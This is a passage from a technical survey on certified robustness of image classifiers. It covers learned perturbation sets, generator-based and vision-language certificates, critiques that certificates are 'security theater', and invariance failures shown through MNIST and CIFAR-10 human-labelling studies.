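None of the pictures has a certificate at 10.2, and Wong and Kolter suspect that the noise is too large for the generator. They give the noise's typical length as 23, close to the learned set's radius of 28. A length of 23 fits noise with a standard deviation of 1 in about 500 dimensions. At σ = 3.19 the length would be about 70, so most of the votes would come from codes far outside the set. The formula still holds there, but the classifier has to label whatever the generator produces from those codes.

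For lighting, the task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. The smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under varied lighting. Its certified accuracy was 12.4% at a radius of 7.35, which contains half of the lighting changes.

These certificates have a further problem when the picture a system receives, x̃, is already a changed version of the original, x. The system applies its random changes on top of the existing one, and two learned changes applied in sequence may not be equivalent to a single learned change. Fischer and colleagues bounded a similar error for rotated pictures, but Wong and Kolter's certificate includes no such bound, so it doesn't guarantee that the smoothed classifier gives x̃ the same answer as x.

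### Following a line through the generator

Certifying the classifier itself avoids that problem, because the certificate then covers every x̃ in S(x), whatever its code. But the generator maps a simple set of codes to a complicated set of images, and bounds on that set quickly become loose.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) restricts the codes to a straight line between two points. If one code produces an object facing left and another produces the same object facing right, the codes between them should produce the positions in between. A network with ReLU layers turns a straight line into a chain of straight segments, which a program can compute exactly.

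The toy network from the first section illustrates this, with a simple fade between pictures in place of a generator. The fade starts at the "eight", (0.6, 0.3), and moves a fraction t of the way to the "two", (0.3, 0.7). The score for "eight" is 0.3 − 0.7t until it reaches zero at t ≈ 0.43, where its slope changes. The score for "two" is 0.05 + 0.1t throughout. The scores are equal at t = 0.3125, so the network's answer is "eight" before that point and "two" after it.

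In this example, only the first 31% of the line has a certificate. If every t is equally likely, the network answers "eight" with probability 0.3125. Mirman and colleagues provide both deterministic proofs and exact values or bounds for such probabilities. A large generator breaks the line into too many pieces to track, so their program, ApproxLine, encloses some of them in simpler shapes. The proof remains sound but can become less precise.

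GCERT, the system in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), extends this approach to many kinds of change and several common types of generator. It requires the space of codes to have independence, so that moving in one direction changes one property of the picture, such as the weather, without changing others, and continuity, so that a gradual movement produces a gradual change. When both hold, a line of codes represents the intended change precisely. The paper reports that its sets for geometric changes are about 60% tighter than those of the best earlier method, and claims the first certificates for weather filters and changes of artistic style.

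A line covers only one change at a time. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) instead certifies whole regions of codes, for generators that learned to slant MNIST digits or add fog to CIFAR-10 pictures. Generators often end with an S-shaped function to keep pixel values in range, but many exact methods handle only functions made of straight pieces. The paper's method starts with rough straight-line bounds on the S-shaped function. If the solver finds a counterexample that the real network does not produce, the method tightens the bounds around that point and tries again.

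In the paper's tests, this procedure certified larger regions than the same tools without refinement, but took moderately longer. The researchers increased the size of each region in steps of 0.02 and gave the tools 20 minutes per step. The slanted-digit problems in the 2026 verification competition are of the same type.

### Changes described in words

All these methods need training data for every kind of change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) replaces that data with a pair of text prompts. A vision-language model converts pictures and texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that it can compare. It classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text embedding is most similar to the picture's.

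Suppose the picture shows gyoza, a kind of dumpling, and the change is to make them more triangular. The prompts are "A photo of a gyoza" and "A photo of triangular gyoza". The certificate works as follows:

1. **Plane.** The embeddings of the two prompts define a flat plane.
2. **Split.** Divide the picture's embedding into a part in this plane and a part at right angles to it.
3. **Turn.** Rotate the part in the plane by an angle φ towards the second prompt, and leave the other part alone.
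4. **Solve.** Find the angles at which another label becomes more similar than "gyoza".

The last step has an exact solution because the lead of one label over another always has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C. With A = 0.03, B = −0.04 and C = 0.01, for example, the lead is 0.04 at φ = 0 and falls to zero at about 48 degrees. Finding the angles where the lead is zero for every competing label divides the whole range of angles into intervals within which the answer doesn't change.

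In the published example, the model's answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the range and then becomes "samosa". For "a soft photo" it becomes "dumplings" after 63%, and for "on a plate" it does not change. Yang, Montague and colleagues report that their certificates matched changes in the model's predictions on both generated and real pictures. They say their method is the first to certify changes in meaning without extra data for each change.

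The calculation is exact, but it applies to embeddings, not pictures. There may be no photograph whose embedding lies on the arc, and a photograph of real triangular gyoza may have an embedding elsewhere. The method assumes that similarity to a prompt measures how strongly a picture has the property the prompt describes. If this is wrong for some property, the certificate covers a different change from the one it is named for. It is also unclear whether the switch to "samosa" is an error, because the real picture closest to the end of the arc in the example was a samosa, so the change may have altered the right answer.

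### Distances in two spaces

Certificates from different latent spaces can rank the same models differently. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a generator that allows two kinds of change. The first moves the latent code slightly, and its size is the ℓ2 length of the move. The second switches named attributes, or concepts, on or off, and its size is the number of switches. Both certificates use smoothing, with Gaussian noise on the code for the first and random switches of the concepts for the second.

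They compared an ordinary image classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the concepts and then chooses a class from them. On generated pictures of birds, the ordinary classifier generally had larger certified radii for movements of the code. For concept switches, the concept bottleneck model's radii were similar to the ordinary classifier's or smaller. The ranking was different under attack: the concept bottleneck model resisted attacks on the code better than the ordinary classifier did, but resisted attacks on the concepts less well.

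The two radii have no common unit, and the radius counted in switches also depends on the list of concepts. On a second dataset, a list of 36 concepts generally gave larger certified radii than a list of 27. A larger radius does not necessarily mean a larger change to the picture, because three switches are a smaller share of the longer list and some concepts overlap.

Switching a few concepts can also change the correct label, because attributes such as colour and beak shape distinguish one bird species from another. A larger radius may then mean the model ignores evidence it should use. Zhang and colleagues could not check this against true labels. They tested only generated pictures on which both models agreed, and used the shared answer as the reference.

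### The generator's errors

The main objection to learned families is that errors in the generator carry over to the proof. A certificate for fog covers only the fog that the generator produces, so if real fog looks different, the classifier can fail on a foggy road even though the proof is correct. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a thesis with a chapter on the slanted-digit and fog certificates, Robey (2024) accepts that such a specification is only as good as its generator, but replies that mismatches between specification and reality are common in formal verification.

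Every other family also fails to match real changes to some degree. The formula for a rotation fills the corners of a picture with black, which no camera does, and a norm ball describes no physical process. An advantage of a learned set is that researchers can measure part of the mismatch by taking pairs of pictures that the generator has not seen and finding the closest picture in the set. Rendered images, for which the exact change is known, allow a similar check.

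The measurements so far show a large gap between the learned set and real corrupted pictures. Wong and Kolter's error of 0.005 on CIFAR-10 is an average over 3,072 colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, the closest picture in the set is typically at an ℓ2 distance of about √(0.005 × 3,072) ≈ 3.9 from the real corrupted picture. If the researchers first standardised the values, as is common, the distance is nearer to 1. One could try to close the gap by certifying a small ℓ2 ball around every generated picture, but the usual radius for CIFAR-10 is only 0.5. At either distance, the certificate usually does not cover the real corrupted picture, even when the generated one looks much like it.

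A generator with a low average error can also make large errors on some pairs. A better test would report the share of new pairs in which the real picture is close enough to the generated one for the certificate to cover the difference. This would give a probability of missing a real change, provided that the new pairs came from the conditions in which the system will operate. The test would still not detect pictures in the set whose true label has changed, because that requires people or another source of correct labels.

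Test pairs also cannot reveal problems with conditions that nobody collected. Wong and Kolter kept Gaussian blur, spatter and increased colour saturation out of training. Their smoothed classifier with the most noise correctly classified 84.7% of pictures with the corruptions it had trained on, but only 65.0% of those with the three new ones. Learning from data removes the need to write a formula for each change, but somebody still has to decide which changes to include in the data.

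## The case that certificates say little about security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that today's certificates may be "security theater", which reassures users more than it protects them. Their argument challenges most advocates of norm balls, named transformations, attacker models and learned sets, who disagree about what a certificate should cover but assume that a certificate over the right set makes a system more secure.

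### Certificates for wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues prefer to describe a certified radius as a lower bound on the distance from an input x to the nearest input with a different predicted class. This is more exact than calling it a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often do. The two descriptions agree only if the model classifies x correctly and nobody has already altered x. If an attacker has altered x, the nearest change in prediction may be to the right class or to another wrong one.

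The toy network from the first section shows how this can happen. It classifies the picture (0.6, 0.3) as an "eight", and its certified ℓ2 radius is half the margin between the two scores. Suppose an attacker brightens only the second pixel, and a person would still read all four pictures below as an eight. The system outputs a label only if the certified radius is at least 0.1.

| Picture | Distance from the original | Network's answer | Certified radius | Does the system answer? |
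|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0 | eight | 0.125 | yes |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | eight | 0.025 | no |
| (0.6, 0.45) | 0.15 | two | 0.025 | no |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.3 | two | 0.175 | yes |

The last picture is a successful attack, and it has a larger certificate than the original. The certificate is correct, because the network classifies every picture within 0.175 of this one as "two".

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate can belong to a right or a wrong answer, so its existence doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certificates because they often lie near a boundary between classes, but the paper calls this a heuristic with no theoretical backing. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on certifiable networks, agrees that wrong answers can be certified. Certifying that an answer is correct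 would require access to the correct answer while the system is in use, and no current method comes close to providing that.

The extreme case in Cullen and colleagues is a classifier that ignores its input. Whatever the picture, it returns one class, say "cat", with probability 0.75. The radius formula for randomized smoothing still applies, because Cohen and colleagues proved it for any base classifier, including one that answers at random. With pA = 0.75 and pB = 0.25, the formula gives

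r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)) = (σ/2)(0.674 + 0.674) = 0.674σ.

A classifier that ignores the picture it is given can still have a certified radius of about 0.34 for every one when the noise level σ is 0.5. Raising σ to 10 increases the radius to 6.74, because the noise does not affect the classifier's predictions. These certificates are all valid even though the classifier is useless.

### Attacks outside the certified set

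The second objection is that a certificate guarantees nothing against perturbations outside the family it covers. Cullen and colleagues give the examples of rotations and shifts, which certificates for small pixel changes are unlikely to cover. The defender ideally has to stop every change that would work, because an attacker needs only one. Cullen and colleagues also say that current certificates are often too small to rule out even imperceptible changes.

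Cullen and colleagues argue that the word "guarantee" keeps users from noticing these limits. Someone who knows a little about adversarial examples and hears of a "certified defense" may conclude that it works in all circumstances. A company that believes this may see no need for other protection.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein showed in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) that certified classifiers can fail as the toy network does. They altered photographs by far more than the certified radius while keeping them natural-looking, and the classifiers certified wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, with smoothing noise of σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for altered pictures and 0.47 for unaltered ones. On ImageNet with the same noise, it was 0.38 for altered pictures and 0.61 for unaltered ones, although the paper's text describes the altered pictures' radii as larger on average.

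Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked networks trained for bound propagation on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. About 33% of the altered pictures received a certificate for a wrong label, while only about 28% of the unaltered pictures received one for the right label. A large certificate is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. The proofs still hold, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, because the certificates never covered changes of this size.

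Certificates can even help an attacker, who can skip the perturbations they cover because none of those will change the model's answer. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an earlier paper from Cullen's group, reports that attackers who use this information find smaller perturbations that do change the answer. Cullen and colleagues therefore want certificates shown only to people with trusted access to the model.

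A faulty certifier can also issue false certificates. Besides the miscalculated Lipschitz constants described earlier, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* found that the same software certified, at any perturbation size, any output in which all classes had equal scores, even though the slightest change can break a tie.

### What certified accuracy measures

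The first reply is that researchers rarely judge a model by its certificates alone. Certified accuracy also requires the correct label, so the classifier that labels every picture "cat" has a certified accuracy of only 10% on CIFAR-10, where one test picture in ten shows a cat. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) makes the same distinction for real classifiers. The radius formula holds even when the wrong class wins the vote. More noise can therefore enlarge the radius, but it raises certified accuracy only if the classifier still recognises the noisy pictures.

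Cullen and colleagues object that such figures require knowing the true class, which nobody knows for a new input. The objection holds for a single input but not for an average. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) reports an MNIST classifier whose test error stays below 5.8% under any ℓ∞ attack of size up to 0.1. Applying this bound on wrong answers to new digits doesn't require their labels, though the conditions on certified accuracy described earlier still apply.

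### Checking the input a system receives

A second reply concerns the systems mentioned earlier that certify each input on arrival and refuse to answer when certification fails. Wong and Kolter note that this check catches every attack within the certified size, ε, but may also reject harmless inputs, and that an accepted answer may still be wrong if the model was already wrong about the original input.

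Mangal and colleagues state a similar result as a theorem: an input that passes the check is not an adversarial example. The theorem applies only to attackers who stay within ε, so Cullen and colleagues are also correct that adversarial examples can have certificates. In the toy example, the "two" that passes the check is 0.3 from the original, three times the distance that the check covers.

The check also makes attacks from outside the ball harder. If the original has a certified radius r, the model answers "eight" everywhere within r of it. To get a certified "two", the attacker has to find a picture for which the model answers "two" everywhere within ε. These two balls cannot overlap, so their centres are at least r + ε apart. For the toy network this minimum distance is 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.225, whereas without the check a change just over 0.125 could be enough.

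Cullen and colleagues are inconsistent: they call the size of the certified ball a reliable proxy for how hard an attack is, but elsewhere deny that a certificate measures effort, because attackers can exploit certificates. Seeing the certificates may shorten an attacker's search, but it cannot reduce how far the attacker must move the input to change the model's prediction.

That distance is often small in practice. If r and ε are both 0.5, the usual ℓ2 size for CIFAR-10, the attacker has to change the picture by at least 1.0. Dimming the picture slightly changes it by far more than that. The certificate rules out small changes but leaves many larger ones available to an attacker who is free to make them.

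For some families, the check also needs a different set from the one researchers usually certify. It needs the set of all originals that the received input could have come from, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls the inverse ball. For a norm ball the two sets are the same, because distance is the same in both directions. They differ for blur, because the certificate described earlier covers pictures blurrier than x, while a system that receives a blurred picture needs a certificate covering sharper ones.

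The same exponential noise can provide one, but with a much lower limit. Let the noise have a mean squared width of 10, and let 99% of the noisy copies of the received picture get the winning label. If the attacker added blur of squared width b, a share e^(−b/10) of the original's noisy copies have at least that much blur. Within this share, the blur beyond b follows the same exponential distribution as the noise on the received picture. The winning label's share at the original is therefore at least 0.99 × e^(−b/10), which is a majority only if

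b < 10 × ln(2 × 0.99) ≈ 6.8.

With the same noise and vote share, the certificate around an unaltered picture reaches about 39. Using that figure for received pictures would overestimate their protection almost sixfold.

### Partial guarantees and overclaiming

A certificate that rules out only some attacks still improves security. Cullen and colleagues accept this but think a false sense of security is likely to cancel the benefit, because users may neglect other defenses or stop improving the model. They offer no example of this happening with certificates. Instead, they compare certificates to differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, where companies can be tempted to use a formal guarantee as advertising. They also call for studies of how the wording of certificates affects users' expectations. Until such studies exist, the charge of security theater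 is a plausible but untested prediction.

One could also answer that overclaiming is a fault of presentation, and that certificates are still a research tool for technical readers. Cullen and colleagues reply that non-technical decision-makers will eventually rely on these claims too.

The wording of some papers supports the critics' complaint. In their abstract, Wong and Kolter describe their method as "guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples" and give the norm limit only in the sentence before. Mangal and colleagues state the limit in the proof of their theorem and the surrounding text, but not in the theorem itself. Both claims are correct in context, but a reader who sees either one alone will take it for a much broader promise. Clearer wording would fix that problem, but it would not make the certificates cover more attacks.

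### Which proposals concern the choice of family

Cullen and colleagues set out six open questions for researchers, of which only one, on the quality of guarantees, is mainly about what a certificate covers. They propose larger certified regions, certificates designed for the threat model of interest, and combinations of several certificates, including some based on measures other than norms, such as edit distance. They add that researchers would have to weigh the extra coverage against the extra computation that multiple certificates require.

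Their question about realistic testing is partly about the size of the perturbation set. They point out that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because the ball around a sample might contain every other sample in the dataset or none of them. They also want tests on more varied data than the standard image collections.

The remaining four questions would be much the same for any family:

- **Use.** How should an organisation combine certificates with its other checks, such as human review and risk assessment?
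- **Deployment.** What do the different methods cost in time and memory? The verification competitions provide such comparisons for bound propagation, but not for smoothing or Lipschitz networks.
- **Other models.** How can certificates extend beyond classifiers, for example to systems that learn by trial and error?
- **Secure code.** How can researchers produce certifiers that others can audit and trust? The suggested model is OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy that checks both its code and its proofs.

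Certifying a better family of perturbations would deal with attackers who use perturbations outside the current one, but it would not prevent certificates for wrong answers. A classifier that always outputs "cat" has a valid certificate for every family, including rotation and fog, because its output never changes.

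## Whether a perturbation in the set can change the right answer

A certificate proves that the model's answer is the same for every input in S(x). This helps only if the right answer is also the same for all of them. Suppose S(x) contains an input x′ whose true label differs from that of x. The model gives both inputs the same answer, so if it classifies x correctly, the certificate proves that it misclassifies x′. Certified accuracy still counts x as a success, because the test set records only the label of x.

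The white stroke from the section on rotations is a "1", and adding a bar turns it into a "7" at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5. If a network classifies the stroke correctly and has a certificate for a radius of 5 around it, the network will also classify this "7" as a "1".

### Two opposite failures

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe two ways in which a model can fail near a picture that it classifies correctly. Both involve a change of size ε or less:

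- **Sensitivity failure.** The true label stays the same, but the model's answer changes. This is the usual adversarial example.
- **Invariance failure.** The true label changes to another class, but the model's answer stays the same.

An invariance failure occurs when a change to a picture gives it a new right answer but the model keeps its old one. A change that makes the picture unrecognisable is not an invariance failure, because it creates no new right answer. Standard robustness tests don't check the true label of an altered picture. They count every changed answer within ε as an error, so if adding a bar to a stroke turns it into a 7, a model that correctly answers "7" gets a worse score.

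Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had introduced invariance failures with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They built an image classifier that can also run backwards. Its output consists of the class scores and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the first one's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient search produced similar pictures for an ordinary network. The paper attributes these failures to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to identify the class but not for using the rest.

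Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the perturbation because invariance failures would otherwise be too easy to find. If a model misread even one "3" as an "8", that image would count as an invariance failure for every "8".

The same model can keep its answer when the right answer changes and change its answer when the right answer stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two classes of points in 500 dimensions, on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates. It is almost perfect on ordinary test points. A typical point on the inner sphere has a length of about 0.14 in the ignored coordinates. Raising this to 0.84 moves the point to the outer sphere, but the classifier's answer cannot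 change. On the outer sphere, shifting some of a point's length into the ignored coordinates can change the classifier's answer even though the point stays on its sphere. An attack that looks only for changed answers would find no failures on the inner sphere.

### Why no radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance **aligned** with the true labels if every picture with the same label as x is closer to x than every picture with a different label. In symbols, if x₁ has the label of x and x₂ does not, then

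dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

The ℓ2 distance is misaligned because the stroke rotated by ten degrees, which is still a "1", is 5.2 away from the upright stroke, while the "7" is only 4.5 away. A perturbation set with a radius of 4.5 or more includes the "7", so a certified model must misread the "7". If the "7" is the nearest picture of any other digit, a smaller radius excludes all other digits, but it also excludes the rotated stroke, so a certified model may still misread that stroke.

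A certified radius that is too large guarantees an error, which a small radius only allows. Large certificates therefore conflict with accuracy, but a perfect classifier is still possible. It would read all three pictures correctly, and its certificate could not reach the "7".

In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes an ImageNet photograph by an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length, spread over the whole photograph, is almost invisible. A classifier's answer should change for the pineapple but not for the noise, yet any ℓ2 ball centered on the original photograph that contains one altered image also contains the other.

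The largest safe radius also varies from picture to picture. Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A single radius for a whole dataset can therefore be too large for some pictures and needlessly small for the rest.

### Why a better distance is hard to build

An obvious remedy is to replace the norm with an aligned distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because an aligned distance immediately provides such a classifier:

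1. **Store.** Keep one correctly labelled picture from each class.
2. **Measure.** For a new picture x, compute its distance to each stored picture.
3. **Answer.** Return the label of the nearest one.

If x is an eight, alignment makes the stored eight closer to x than any picture that is not an eight, so the nearest stored picture is the eight and the answer is right. Ten stored pictures would be enough to classify every possible handwritten digit. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one can define an aligned distance that is 0 if two pictures get the same answer and 1 if they don't.

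A certificate needs only a set around x in which the label doesn't change, and a small enough ball usually meets that condition. Alignment requires more, since any two eights, however different, must be closer to each other than either is to a three. The lemma therefore matters less for certificates than for the more ambitious goal of finding a set that contains every harmless change and no harmful one.

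Researchers have tried to approximate an aligned distance. Nobody can compute the true perceptual distance efficiently, so *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two pictures produce in a neural network. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can often reverse such a metric's ranking of two pictures by their similarity to a reference. Projected Displacement, the measure based on training pictures from other classes, is another approximation.

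*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with people's judgements of small changes, and cautions against using pixel norms, network-based distances, or SSIM, a common image-quality measure. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in attacks. Half of those did so because other papers had, and none gave evidence that the norms match human perception.

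### Changing digits inside the certified set

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, the only vision dataset at the time for which researchers could train models to withstand large norm-bounded changes. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for a similar picture of a different digit. It could rotate the candidates by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to six pixels, slant them and resize them. It then moved the value of every pixel in the test digit towards that of the selected picture, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. The ℓ0 version copied only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary to change the digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

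Forty evaluators then each labelled 100 pictures of digits, half of them unaltered. In the paper, a label counts as changed if at least 70% of the evaluators chose the same new digit.

| Change | Method | Pictures with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | by hand | 88% |
| ℓ0, typically 25 pixels | automated | 55% |

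(Some of these rates may use a looser rule. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues describes an earlier version of the experiment. Its table also has 21% and 55%, but its text gives 14 and 48 pictures out of 100 at the 70% threshold.)

The white stroke helps explain the jump between 0.3 and 0.4 in the hand-made pictures. With a limit of 0.3, someone can dim the stroke from 1 to 0.7 and add a bar of brightness 0.3, which leaves a faint bar beside a bright stroke. With a limit of 0.4, the stroke can fall to 0.6 and the bar can rise to 0.4, and together they look much more like a "7". At 0.5, both could be the same grey. A uniformly grey picture is within 0.5 of every possible picture, so no model can have certificates of that size for two pictures with different answers.

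The most important test used a network by Zhang, Chen and others with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ size of 0.4. On the 100 automated pictures of that size, it gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63%. On the hand-made pictures, it agreed with them on 12%. People had changed their answers on 37% of the automated pictures and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that keeps its original answer would be expected to agree with them at these rates. The errors therefore come from the choice of S(x), and any other network with the same certificates would make them too.

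If the 50 digits are typical, 88% of test digits have a picture within 0.4 that people would label differently. Since 87% of test digits have a certificate, at least 75% have both a certificate and such a picture. The model is certain to be wrong somewhere in S(x) for each of these digits, so its real accuracy under the worst change of size 0.4 is at most about 25%. With only 50 digits, this estimate could be off by several percentage points.

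Tramèr and colleagues also claim that training for robustness makes invariance failures more common. On automatically generated pictures with perturbations of size 0.4 whose label had changed, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, one of the strongest MNIST defenses, gave it 8% of the time. But such comparisons depend on the undefended network. On relabelled pictures with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people 0% of the time in an earlier version of the experiment and 33% of the time in the later paper.

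A more controlled test by Tramèr and colleagues gives better support. They trained the same kind of network against attacks ranging in size from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less as the attacks got larger. Even training against changes smaller than 0.1 made the networks worse than undefended ones on the label-changing pictures. Those pictures lie well outside a ball of radius 0.1, so the errors are a side effect of the training that a certificate for that ball would not require.

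Robust training can also have the opposite effect on a network's internal representation. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) constructed pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures that a network represents almost identically, and tested whether people also found them similar. With the common ResNet18 design, people agreed with the network 96% of the time after robust training and 0.17% after standard training. With the VGG16 design, robust training raised agreement only to 39%. Tramèr and colleagues regard such findings as compatible with their own, which concern the network's final answer and changes of limited size. A network's inner layers can keep the information that distinguishes two digits even when the network gives both the same label.

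### How a wrong classifier passes the test

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial problem to explain how a network can misread so many digits and still score well on unseen test pictures. Each input has a true class z, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals z/2, and its sign defines the true label. The second feature, x₂, equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2 and −z otherwise. The remaining features are noisy and contain only faint traces of the class.

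In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the true class only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless for predicting the class. But people clean data before publishing it, for example by discarding unusual inputs, and this can strengthen accidental correlations. The model represents cleaning by lowering k to just above 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the true class about 95% of the time. The labelling process also mislabels a small share of the data, say 1%.

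Now compare a classifier that returns the sign of x₁ with one that returns the sign of x₂. Since x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5, a change of more than 0.5 can flip its sign, and the true label changes with it. Since x₂ is 1 or −1, a change of 0.99 cannot flip its sign.

| Classifier | Certified accuracy at ℓ∞ size 0.49 | Certified accuracy at ℓ∞ size 0.99 | Agreement with the true label after the worst change up to 0.99 |
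|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of x₂ | about 95% | about 95% | 0% |

At size 0.49 the better classifier has the higher score. At 0.99 the ranking reverses, and the higher score goes to a classifier that an attacker can make wrong on every input. For example, an attacker who receives x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 only has to lower x₁ to −0.1. This changes the true label to −1, but the second classifier still outputs +1, as its certificate guarantees.

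The paper also claims that the most accurate classifier for the cleaned data would be fragile, because it would combine many of the faint features. This doesn't follow from the definitions. The sign of x₁ already gives the true class, so the other features cannot improve the prediction. This problem doesn't affect the argument about x₂.

MNIST may contain features like x₂. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than one half as an example. This number predicts eights fairly well in MNIST but presumably has little to do with whether a digit is an eight in general. Changes of up to 0.4 hardly affect it, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. The test set also cannot expose the problem. Two pictures with different answers can both have certificates of size 0.4 only if they differ by more than 0.8 at some pixel. MNIST digits of different classes normally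 do, because one has a white stroke somewhere the other has a black background. The certified network fails on grey pictures that are missing from the dataset, and adding more digits would not supply them.

### Whether certificates for natural images go this far

MNIST is unusual because researchers can certify robustness to such large perturbations on it. For colour photographs, the question is whether the perturbations that certificates can now cover are large enough to change people's answers.

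Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested with 399 participants whether perturbations can change the label people give a picture. One group labelled unaltered pictures. A second labelled pictures altered to fool a network, and a third labelled pictures with changes of similar size designed to mislead people as well. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 change of 6, the three groups gave the original label 93%, 89% and 57% of the time. With an ℓ∞ change of 0.1, they did so 91%, 79% and 36% of the time. On MNIST, where a researcher edited about 4.5% of the pixels by hand, the third group gave the original label only 3% of the time.

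These results show that a perturbation with a small norm can still change the correct label, but most of them involve larger perturbations than current certificates cover. An ℓ2 change of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 size of 0.5, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes may not be able to fool people. Participants were also much less confident about the misleading CIFAR-10 pictures than about the originals, so many of those pictures may have become unclear instead of changing class. By contrast, participants were nearly as confident about the edited MNIST digits as about unaltered ones.

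Later papers disagree about CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat changes of this size as imperceptible, so every picture in the ball keeps its label. At 16/255 they find some pictures unchanged and others partly changed, and at 32/255 many pictures change class. They judge this from example pictures and did not study how people label them.

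In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with perturbations of size 8/255, and their best network misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 altered pictures. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one human gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the humans chose the same wrong class as the network, so about 280 pictures, or 3% of the test set, appear to have changed class. The other invalid pictures were too unclear to recognise.

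The 3% is a rough figure because all three human raters belonged to the research team. They also misread about 11% of the same pictures before the attack, so some were already ambiguous. But the attacks were designed to fool a network, not people, and a deliberate search might find more changed labels. Addepalli and colleagues may therefore be right about most pictures at 8/255 but wrong about a few.

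The table compares common certified sizes with sizes at which researchers have reported changed labels.

| Data and norm | Certified size | Reported label changes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 to 0.4 | 21% to 26% of pictures at 0.3, 37% to 88% at 0.4 |
| MNIST, ℓ0 | 8 pixels (median in Levine and Feizi) | 55% of pictures, typically with 25 pixels changed |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | about 3% of pictures at 8/255 |
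| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | people often wrong or unsure at 6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.0 | individual examples at 19 and 22 |

On ImageNet the gap is wide. Tramèr and colleagues point out that small objects are the most vulnerable, because a small ℓ2 change can hide one. Suppose an object differs from its background by 0.3 in each of the three colour values. A change of length 1.0 can then erase fewer than four pixels, so only an object about two pixels across could disappear. But examples at 19 and 22 don't establish the smallest change that can alter a label. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs, produced by attacks on robust networks, misled people.

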